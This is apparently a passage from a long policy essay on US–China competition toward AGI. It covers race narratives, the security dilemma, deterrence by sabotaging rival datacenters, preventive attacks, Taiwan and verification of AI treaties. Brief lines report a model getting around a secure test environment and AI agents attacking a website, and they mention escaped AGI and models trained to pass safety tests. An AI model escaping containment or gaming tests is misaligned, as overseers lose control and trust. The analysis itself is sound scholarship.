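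Official statements are weak evidence of what China intends, because a country that is behind benefits if others share their technology and lift their restrictions. China's ambassador in Washington, quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), called for shared "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said much the same in October. Either could have been sincere or trying to gain time. The frameworks are somewhat better evidence, since Chinese developers have to take notice of them.

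Less is public about military AI. China's 2019 defense white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its armed forces. But a technology park near Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026 displays chips designed for nuclear missiles, according to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* article. Neither account shows whether China has a military AGI program.

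The clearest Chinese commitment to superintelligence has come from a company, Alibaba. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and set out a path to superintelligence that would improve itself. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

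### Two readings of the evidence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West. He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and that its leaders had not made it a national goal. They wrote that the real race to AGI was between American companies. Triolo thinks American policy sacrificed cooperation on safety to prevent a speculative Chinese advantage.

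The story has been useful to American companies. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

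However, a company can profit from a true warning, so these motives justify checking the claim but do not refute it. The critics are also less independent of one another than they look, because Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

On the opposing reading, China is close behind, capable, and turning toward AGI. Its best public models trail American ones by about half a year. State-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks committed hundreds of billions more. On this view, the few words about AGI in the Five-Year Plan are an early sign of a new priority, and the "nationwide system" is how China would pursue it. Graylin, who thinks the story of a race to AGI is incomplete, still accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition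 is real.

The funding figures are less alarming than they appear. $184 billion over 24 years is under $8 billion a year, spread across AI companies of every kind. American private investment in AI was $285 billion in 2025 alone. The newer Chinese commitments are large enough to matter, but they would be evidence of a race to AGI only if much of the money went into frontier models.

The two readings lead to different predictions:

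| | If China mainly wants to use AI | If China is turning toward AGI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Many companies and cities share it | The state gathers it for a few large projects | No concerted move to centralize it by May 2026 |
| Public money | Mostly for factories, hospitals and robots | Large sums for training frontier models | Plans stress applications, but also core technology |
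| Best models | Companies release them openly | Companies or the state keep them back | The leading public models are open-weight |
| Researchers | They travel and publish freely | The state restricts travel and publication | Beijing has told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States |

Most of this fits the first reading better. The travel advice fits the second, though a government might also give it because it feared that another country would arrest or recruit its experts. It would be a more worrying sign if China's leading companies stopped releasing their best models, but they might do that only to charge for them. A secret project would leave less evidence, especially before it needed large datacenters.

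An official in Beijing who looked for the same signs in the United States would find more of them. American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, they keep their best models closed, and their president talks constantly about winning. The official might conclude that these companies were mostly racing one another, but an AGI that OpenAI built to beat Anthropic would be as dangerous to China as one built to beat China.

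### How alarm can start a race

International relations scholars call it a *security dilemma* when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. Even if both states want only safety, the second responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

Suppose Washington and Beijing would each start a crash AGI program if it put the chance that the other had one above 40%, and each currently puts that chance at 30%. Neither starts. Then an American speech about dominance raises Beijing's estimate to 45%, and Beijing starts a program. When American satellites photograph the new datacenters, Washington's estimate jumps to 90%, and Washington starts one too. Officials there would probably conclude that they had been right about China all along, even though the speech had prompted Beijing to start.

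Alarm can have this effect in something like the trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma there would be no restraint for it to destroy.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the language of racing before most governments were discussing AGI. Their paper *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) treated the story of a race as a danger separate from an actual race. They thought either could encourage people to neglect safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They also acknowledged that the language reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly warned that talk of an AI arms race introduced significant new risks.

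There is some evidence that American policy has affected Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how officials who want caution lose arguments at home when the rival announces a race.

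Chinese officials have also responded to American technology itself. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for much stronger AI security. American restrictions on chips have led Beijing to focus more on making its own. Neither response amounts to a race to AGI, and a cautious government should want better security. But a domestic supply of advanced chips would make it easier for China to race later.

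TIME watched former officials, academics and AI researchers play through a similar spiral in a game called *Intelligence Rising*. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. At one stage no team had spent anything on safety research, and the game ended with an AI wiping out humanity. The designers wrote the rules on the assumption that AGI was near and dangerous, so the ending is no evidence about AGI. The players' neglect of safety is more informative, although people take risks in a game that they might not take in office.

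### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Americans who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939 had good reason, since Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942, German officials decided a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war and kept the research fairly small. The Manhattan Project expanded enormously that same year. So for most of the war, the United States was racing against a country that was putting little effort into building a bomb.

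American alarm did not make Germany race, mainly because the Germans did not know about it. The news of Hiroshima astonished captured German physicists. The Soviet Union did know through its spies, and had a small program of its own by 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to build a bomb as fast as possible. The American program, begun out of fear of Germany, thus helped start a race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb eventually anyway, but probably less urgently.

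During the missile gap scare, the Soviet Union knew about the American alarm and encouraged it. After it launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed gap. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

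It was a mistake to predict what Soviet factories would build from what they could build. People make the same mistake when they infer from China's ability to build AGI that it must be trying to build it first.

Correcting the estimate did not stop the buildup. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, as Americans had wrongly believed it did in 1960. American alarm was only one cause of the Soviet buildup, since the Soviet leadership had changed and had its own reasons to want more missiles, including its humiliation over Cuba.

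These cases are famous partly because the fears were exaggerated. By contrast, Germany was rearming in the 1930s, and Britain responded too slowly. History is therefore no general reason to dismiss alarm about a rival, but states still have reason to check what the rival is building before starting a crash program, and to decide beforehand what would justify stopping one.

### Worrying without provoking the rival

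The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes this hard, because the same model can repair software or attack it. Still, some ways of acting on early worry are much easier to recognize as defensive than others.

A crash program to build AGI is among the most provocative steps a government can take, even if its purpose is to make AGI safe. A rival can see the datacenters but not the motive, and the government could change its mind about how to use AGI once it had it. Talk of dominance is also provocative, and a government would give up almost nothing by stopping it. Testing one's own models, securing hospital computers and keeping people in charge of weapons give a rival little to fear. The planning exercises that Sullivan organized required no new weapons or public threats.

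Restrictions on chips fall somewhere between, because the other country can easily take them for an attempt to keep it weak. They can also make harmless measures look hostile. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to protect ports, communications networks and sensitive technologies, and Washington issued its new chip rule the same day. The declaration did not name China, but a Chinese spokeswoman objected the next day to "exclusive groupings." Beijing probably would not have minded better security for a port in Japan by itself, but here it was part of a coalition's effort to keep technology from unnamed "hostile actors."

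Monitoring can also be provocative, depending on the method. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the incident wrecked a summit in Paris. Satellites gathered similar information without entering Soviet airspace and caused far less trouble. In AI, counting datacenters from orbit is relatively safe. Breaking into a laboratory's computers to see what its models can do might reveal more, but the laboratory could not easily tell the intrusion apart from preparation for sabotage.

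Of the ways to act on worry about loss of control, safety research is the one both sides are most likely to welcome. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and that it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Both countries could use the research. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a secure test environment at AISI, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But governments might share methods for detecting dangerous behavior more readily than methods for making a system obey, since obedient systems make better weapons.

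Even safety work can become part of the rivalry if it leaves the other side out. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke criticized the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes and the American trade restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Politicians also have an incentive to present safety work as part of the competition. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks said of Washington. An American safety program might be easier to fund if its supporters promised it would help beat China, but Chinese officials would also hear that promise.

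## Deterring a rival's project by threat of sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AGI, whether or not the rival could control it, might try to stop the rival from finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten sabotage, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In this standoff, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

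Either the United States or China could be the saboteur. Most critics assume that the United States is ahead and China makes the threats, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine China in the lead and ask how the United States would respond. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete.

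Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on anyone's datacenters. They predict that states will threaten such attacks, and they also recommend ways to keep the resulting standoff stable. The prediction could be right even if the recommendations are bad.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

To deter a rival by threatening sabotage, a state has to detect the project, recognize when it becomes dangerous, be able to stop it, convince the rival that it would, and keep the conflict from spreading. Each of these is harder than its equivalent in nuclear deterrence.

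| Step | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the danger | Radar and satellites can see missiles coming | Datacenters are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Recognizing the threshold | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually |
| Being able to act | Some weapons will almost certainly survive and reach their targets | Sabotage may only delay the project |
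| Making the threat credible | The victim has little left to lose by retaliating | The saboteur acts first and has a great deal to lose |
| Limiting escalation | Both sides expect disaster, so neither tests the threat | Small attacks could grow into large ones |

Much of this comparison follows Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which builds partly on a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restated the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the threats would be credible, that states would have good enough intelligence about each other, or that they could identify a threshold for acting.

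The penalty for a failed bid is also much smaller. A government that launches a nuclear attack may lose its cities, while one whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only some datacenters and a year or two. Suppose a project costs $500 billion and success would be worth $50 trillion. If the builder loses only the project when sabotage works, trying is still worthwhile unless the sabotage has at least a 99% chance of working. In the nuclear case, if the harm from retaliation would be ten times the possible gain from attacking, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel that gain.

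If each sabotage attempt had a 60% chance of success, five independent attempts would have a 99% chance of stopping the project. Real attempts would not be independent, because the victim would learn from each one. A saboteur could instead threaten something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that rises from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on datacenters. The more severe threats would deter a rival more strongly, but the rival would also have more reason to doubt that anyone would carry them out.

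### Seeing the project and deciding when to act

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that its proposers underestimate how hard this is. Satellites can find large datacenters for now, but Wildeford and Delaney think developers could spread their work over many sites or move it underground.

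False alarms may be as serious a problem as missed bids for superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival is making such a bid. Suppose a state's spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time, but would mistake ordinary development for one 10% of the time. Their alarms would then be correct only 32% of the time. A state that acted on every alarm would sabotage about two ordinary projects for each dangerous one, and the victims would see this as unprovoked aggression.

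Even if a state knew everything about a rival's project, it would have to decide how much progress would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which the rival advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify one. An unsigned comment on their article, which speaks for those who proposed MAIM, answers that using thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research would be a clear red line. It says this process would probably take months, during which another state could notice and disrupt it.

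This is a better red line than a test score, but companies will approach it gradually. A foreign government watching Anthropic's share of AI-led research climb would have to choose the share at which to act, and the company could stop publishing it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, raised the opposite problem, that such a process might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. An earlier red line would allow more time to respond, but it would also prohibit more of the work AI companies already do every day, so they would resist it more.

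Delaney partly defends vague red lines. NATO has not told Russia exactly what an intruding aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if intrusions never had consequences. A saboteur could also show its limits by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate. A state that misjudges the limits on air intrusions loses an aircraft, but ambiguity works less well when one misjudgment could be decisive.

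Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a state might not know who had attacked it, because advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. A second comment replies that they confuse attacks by AI with attacks on AI projects, and that a missile strike on a datacenter would be easy to attribute. Covert sabotage might still be hard to attribute, and a government could blame its main rival for damage caused by a third country or an accident.

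### Whether sabotage would work and anyone would believe the threat

Sabotage can destroy machines, but the people who ran them still know how to build AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild its datacenters or move its project elsewhere. But Delaney also notes that computing power is centralized and fairly easy to damage. Protecting it would take money and time, and a rival might catch up in the meantime. After an attack, a state might also hesitate to use a model in war if it suspected that a rival had tampered with it.

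Sabotage could become harder as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think deterrence is a better policy than racing, warn that a leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair its own software flaws. If the project became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten it only with missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

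Stealing the leading model might be a less violent substitute. According to the second comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, theft is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would help a state that feared domination but not one that feared loss of control, because two governments would then have a system that perhaps neither could control.

A threat also has to be believable, and the target can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might so prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. American leaders might reason the same way about a Chinese project. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so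 Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

Custom also undermines the threat of sabotage. Governments regard training AI as ordinary business and firing missiles at a datacenter as an act of war. That custom weakened a little in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was in a conflict with the United States at the time, and neither country it hit has nuclear weapons. A peacetime attack on a datacenter in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be a much larger step.

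Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one person's judgments, and he treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected a fierce response.

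His figures also imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does *not* back down. So in two of every five cases in which China acts, deterrence has failed and two nuclear powers are in open confrontation. Even when the threat works, the benefit might be modest, because six months is short compared with the years some preparations for AGI would take.

### Vulnerable or resilient datacenters

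The defenders of MAIM have conceded part of this. In the second comment, they agree that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. They argue that these problems are not yet serious, because there are few frontier datacenters and their security is terrible, but that states will eventually have to address them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja describe sabotage as an impulse that states could redirect into a framework for deterrence if they adopted the right stabilizing measures. On this view, governments have to build stability, so evidence that they haven't yet done so no longer refutes the case for MAIM.

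Some of the measures are uncontroversial, such as telling a rival which projects would alarm you. Keeping AI projects vulnerable is more difficult. States might leave their datacenters unhardened and put them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as a precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

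Others draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict and partly to protect its own progress. Mazarr also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

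Both lessons are sound, because Cold War stability depended on exposed cities and well-protected weapons. Which lesson applies to a datacenter depends on the main danger. If it is that one state will pull ahead and dominate the rest, hardening a datacenter is like building a missile defense, and leaving it exposed reassures the rival. But an exposed datacenter is like an unprotected missile silo, and invites attack, if the main danger is that a frightened rival will strike first.

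Each choice also affects loss of control. A state could shut down an escaped AGI more easily if the system depended on a few large datacenters than if it ran on dozens of hardened sites, each designed to keep working after the others had failed. But weak security that lets a rival sabotage a project also lets criminals steal the model. Delaney observes that supporters of MAIM have reason to oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, which is hard to accept for anyone worried about what a thief might do with an AGI.

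### When states attack first

Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat. In a *preventive attack*, a state uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Preemption, by contrast, means striking first against an attack that has begun or is clearly imminent. A state could launch a preventive attack because deterrence had failed, or without having tried deterrence.

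Burdette and Demelash's working paper from May 2025, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework for judging when AGI might provoke a preventive attack. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the framework has four variables: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The version of the paper that RAND later published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low.

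States have sabotaged or bombed rivals' weapons programs several times. The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear program during the Second World War. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel later used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear program. In each case the attacker thought it could do real damage, and the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The attacks delayed the programs but usually did not end them. In a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, the defense scholar John Arquilla judges that the raid on Osirak set back Saddam Hussein's plans without ending his ambitions. Iraq's rebuilt program moved slowly, so Saddam had no bomb to deter the coalition that drove him out of Kuwait in 1991. Some historians think, however, that the raid also made him more determined to get one. Cyberattacks did not stop Iran's program, and in June 2025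 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

States have more often considered such attacks and decided against them. After the Second World War, while only the United States had the bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, but the United States did not try it. In 1963 the Kennedy administration wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would cooperate against China's nuclear program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested a bomb the following year. By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites and asked how the United States would react, but it never attacked.

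The governments that held back did so because they could not be sure of destroying everything, feared a wider war, and could hope to live with a nuclear-armed rival. The 1969 case is the closest to a Chinese-American confrontation over AGI, because China already had a few nuclear weapons. The United States has also used cyber sabotage against North Korea's nuclear program, so a nuclear arsenal does not rule out covert measures. But the sabotage did not disarm North Korea and was a much smaller step than bombing. These cases give some reason to expect covert interference between nuclear powers and much less reason to expect airstrikes.

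AGI could change this calculation if leaders came to believe that they could not tolerate a rival having it. Suppose a government thinks that waiting carries a 30% chance of domination, that an attack would halve that chance, and that an attack also carries a 10% chance of nuclear war. Attacking makes sense only if domination would be at least two-thirds as bad as nuclear war. If the government puts the chance of domination at 10% instead, domination would have to be at least twice as bad as nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win.

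Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is mostly about a frightened laggard stopping a frontrunner. But a state that already has AGI knows much better what the technology is worth, and it may have better means of attacking. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, similarly suggests that a state with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals get their own. If so, countries that lose the race could become targets when they try to catch up, which gives a laggard another reason to prepare its defenses early.

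### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so any conflict there would directly affect AGI development. Hendrycks and colleagues consider American dependence on these chips a serious weakness and want the United States to make more of them at home.

If China wanted to slow American AI, it could blockade Taiwan instead of attacking datacenters on American soil. A blockade would cut off new chips, and Beijing could present it as part of a much older dispute over the island. China would also lose access to Taiwanese chips, but American export controls have already forced it to prepare for that. Washington would struggle to tell whether the blockade was about the island, AI or both, and it might respond to the most threatening interpretation.

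A blockade would be a poor last resort, however. It would stop the supply of new chips but leave every installed chip running. If the United States were six months from AGI, it might finish with the chips it had, and the blockade would give it a reason to hurry. A blockade could slow the project much more if it began several years earlier, but it would lose much of its effect as new American chip factories opened. A government in Beijing that took AGI seriously might therefore see an advantage in acting early, though a war over Taiwan would do China enormous harm whatever its effect on American AI.

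A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI projects. Delaney remarks that if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. The same would apply to American attacks on Chinese datacenters. Even if neither government had planned to go to war over AGI, each would have a list of the other's most valuable computing sites and less reason to spare them.

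### Early worry and the fear of a deadline

MAIM requires leaders to worry about AGI before it exists, because a state cannot deter a project it ignores until the project is finished. But Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. So the beliefs that would make leaders take MAIM seriously are largely the ones that would tempt them to attack. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, while staying quiet would leave leaders unprepared.

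The trap is less severe if a government can worry early without believing that it is about to run out of time to act. Imagine a government that sees a 20% chance that a rival's new datacenter is part of a bid for superintelligence. If it expects to still be able to stop the project in two years, it can wait, gather intelligence and negotiate. But if the rival is about to move everything underground, the government has to choose between attacking now on the same 20% suspicion and losing the option.

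Hardening datacenters can therefore be most dangerous while the work is under way, even if the finished defenses would make an attack less attractive. A state that plans to protect its AI industry would do better to start years before AGI is close, when a rival has less reason to think it must attack soon or lose the chance. Red lines are also easier to discuss while neither state is near one. Delaney expects that even a standoff based on sabotage would last only if each side could check that the other was not secretly preparing to break out, because otherwise each would feel pressure to move first.

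## Agreements, verification and the US–China talks

A state that doesn't want to rely on threats of sabotage can try to reach an agreement with its rival. The two could agree to report AI accidents, share safety research, limit the largest training runs, pause work on more capable systems, or build AGI jointly. These options are listed roughly from least to most demanding. Some would help if a rival lost control of its AGI but would do nothing about a rival that kept control.

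### What states could agree on

An agreement to report accidents helps mostly when control has failed, because it gives a government a way to tell its rival that it did not order an attack. But a government could order an attack and then claim that its system had escaped, so a denial alone would not be very convincing. It would be more convincing if the government also helped to stop the system, for example by identifying the computers running it.

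Governments dislike admitting such failures. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. States can evidently agree on notification quickly, at least after a disaster.

A limit on training runs would delay a rival's AGI whether or not the rival could control it. If the limit lets both states increase their computing power at the same fixed rate, the frontrunner can keep its lead, whereas a fixed ceiling would let the laggard catch up. Washington would therefore presumably prefer a limit on growth and Beijing a ceiling. Neither kind of limit would stop a government from connecting an existing model to its weapons.

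A moratorium would hold off both dangers for as long as it lasted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes a strict one. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. States would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to register could not exceed the training limit quickly.

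Such a treaty would stop AI companies from training successors to the models they sell today. It has a little support in Congress. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A pause has to end at some point, and if both sides kept their chips and engineers, the side with more of them would have the advantage as soon as it ended.

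The most demanding option is a joint project. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international body build the most advanced AI and that everyone else be required to stop. No state would own the system, but somebody would still have to give it orders, and the government whose soldiers guarded the building might seize it. Without competitors, the project could take its time over safety, but if it lost control, the harm would be the same as if a national project had. States would also have to make sure that nobody was running a second project in secret, which would take all the inspections a moratorium requires, and the Baruch Plan had already failed over inspections.

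### Sharing safety research

Sharing safety research makes a rival's AGI less likely to escape, but it also makes that AGI a more dependable weapon and may help the rival finish sooner. On the earlier values, an uncontrolled AGI is a harm of 1, a rival's controlled AGI is 0.5 and the government's own controlled AGI is 0. Suppose the government has a 60% chance of arriving first and an 80% chance of keeping control, while the rival has a 70% chance of keeping control. The expected harm is 0.38. If shared research raises the rival's chance of control to 80%, the harm falls to 0.36. But if it also raises the rival's chance of arriving first from 40% to 45%, the harm returns to 0.38. A government that considered a rival's controlled AGI only a tenth as bad as an uncontrolled one would still benefit from sharing in that case, with the harm falling from 0.27 to 0.24.

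The worry that sharing safety work could speed up a rival is realistic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into useful products. Tests for dangerous behavior are safer to share, since a developer can use them to find a model's faults without making it more capable. A careless developer might still train the model to pass the tests without fixing the faults.

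Governments faced a similar choice over whether to share the electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s, American officials described the idea publicly, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy it. In the 1990s, China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. States may likewise be willing to tell each other which AI safety methods work while keeping their source code secret.

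### What inspectors could count

Verification usually starts with computing power, because AI chips are physical objects and only a few factories make the best ones. The size of a training run, measured in operations, is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips and their cooling would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A state would find it hard to hide such a site from satellites or from whoever supplies its electricity.

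| What to check | How to check it | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, random visits | Chips sold before counting began, or smuggled |
| Datacenters | Satellite photographs, visits | Small or underground sites |
| Power | Electricity records, heat visible from above | Sites with their own generators |
| Training runs | Records kept by the chips and the developer | Runs on unregistered chips |
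| Algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers | Almost anything, since a new method can fit in a short file |

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a state had registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Chips that were never registered are a more serious problem. If a country had a million H100s and declared 980,000, the other 20,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five months. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China, so any first count would probably miss some. Inspectors could compare a country's declaration with factory records, but they would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and China is trying to make more of its own chips.

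Better algorithms weaken any limit based on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after four years about 450 chips could do the work of the 29,000, and they could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A treaty could lower its limit every year to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find and visit far more sites. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. That restriction would be much harder to verify and would mean policing what scientists work on.

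### Inspecting the work without exposing secrets

Counting chips shows how much a country could train, but inspectors would also need to know what it had trained. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of each training run, with the data and settings needed to repeat it. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and ask the developer which run each came from. They would then repeat a small part of that run to check whether it produced the same fingerprint. A developer that had used the chips for a secret run could not account for that run's fingerprints.

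The log contains the information that a company or army most wants to protect. One solution is to repeat the run on computers in a sealed room and release only whether the results match. Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under a 1987 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, but a Soviet factory at Votkinsk kept making a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors lived near the factory and used an X-ray machine at the gate to measure what was leaving without studying the design.

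Both sides would have to trust the inspection equipment. The inspected country would worry that it was a spying device, and the inspectors that their hosts had rigged it. The two sides could build 20 identical machines together, let each side choose a few at random to take apart, and use the rest. This would catch crude tampering, though finding a flaw deliberately built into a chip is much harder than finding one in an X-ray machine.

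Inspections can reveal a site's weaknesses as well as its secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often fail to agree because monitoring good enough to catch cheating would also help an enemy plan an attack. An inspector who learned how a datacenter was cooled would know how to disable it. States that threatened each other's AI projects with sabotage would find such inspections especially hard to accept.

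Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could in principle read a rival's code, report only whether it broke the rules, and delete what it had seen. But each side would have to trust the inspector's code. If the inspector depended on AGI, it would also come too late to verify a treaty meant to prevent AGI.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

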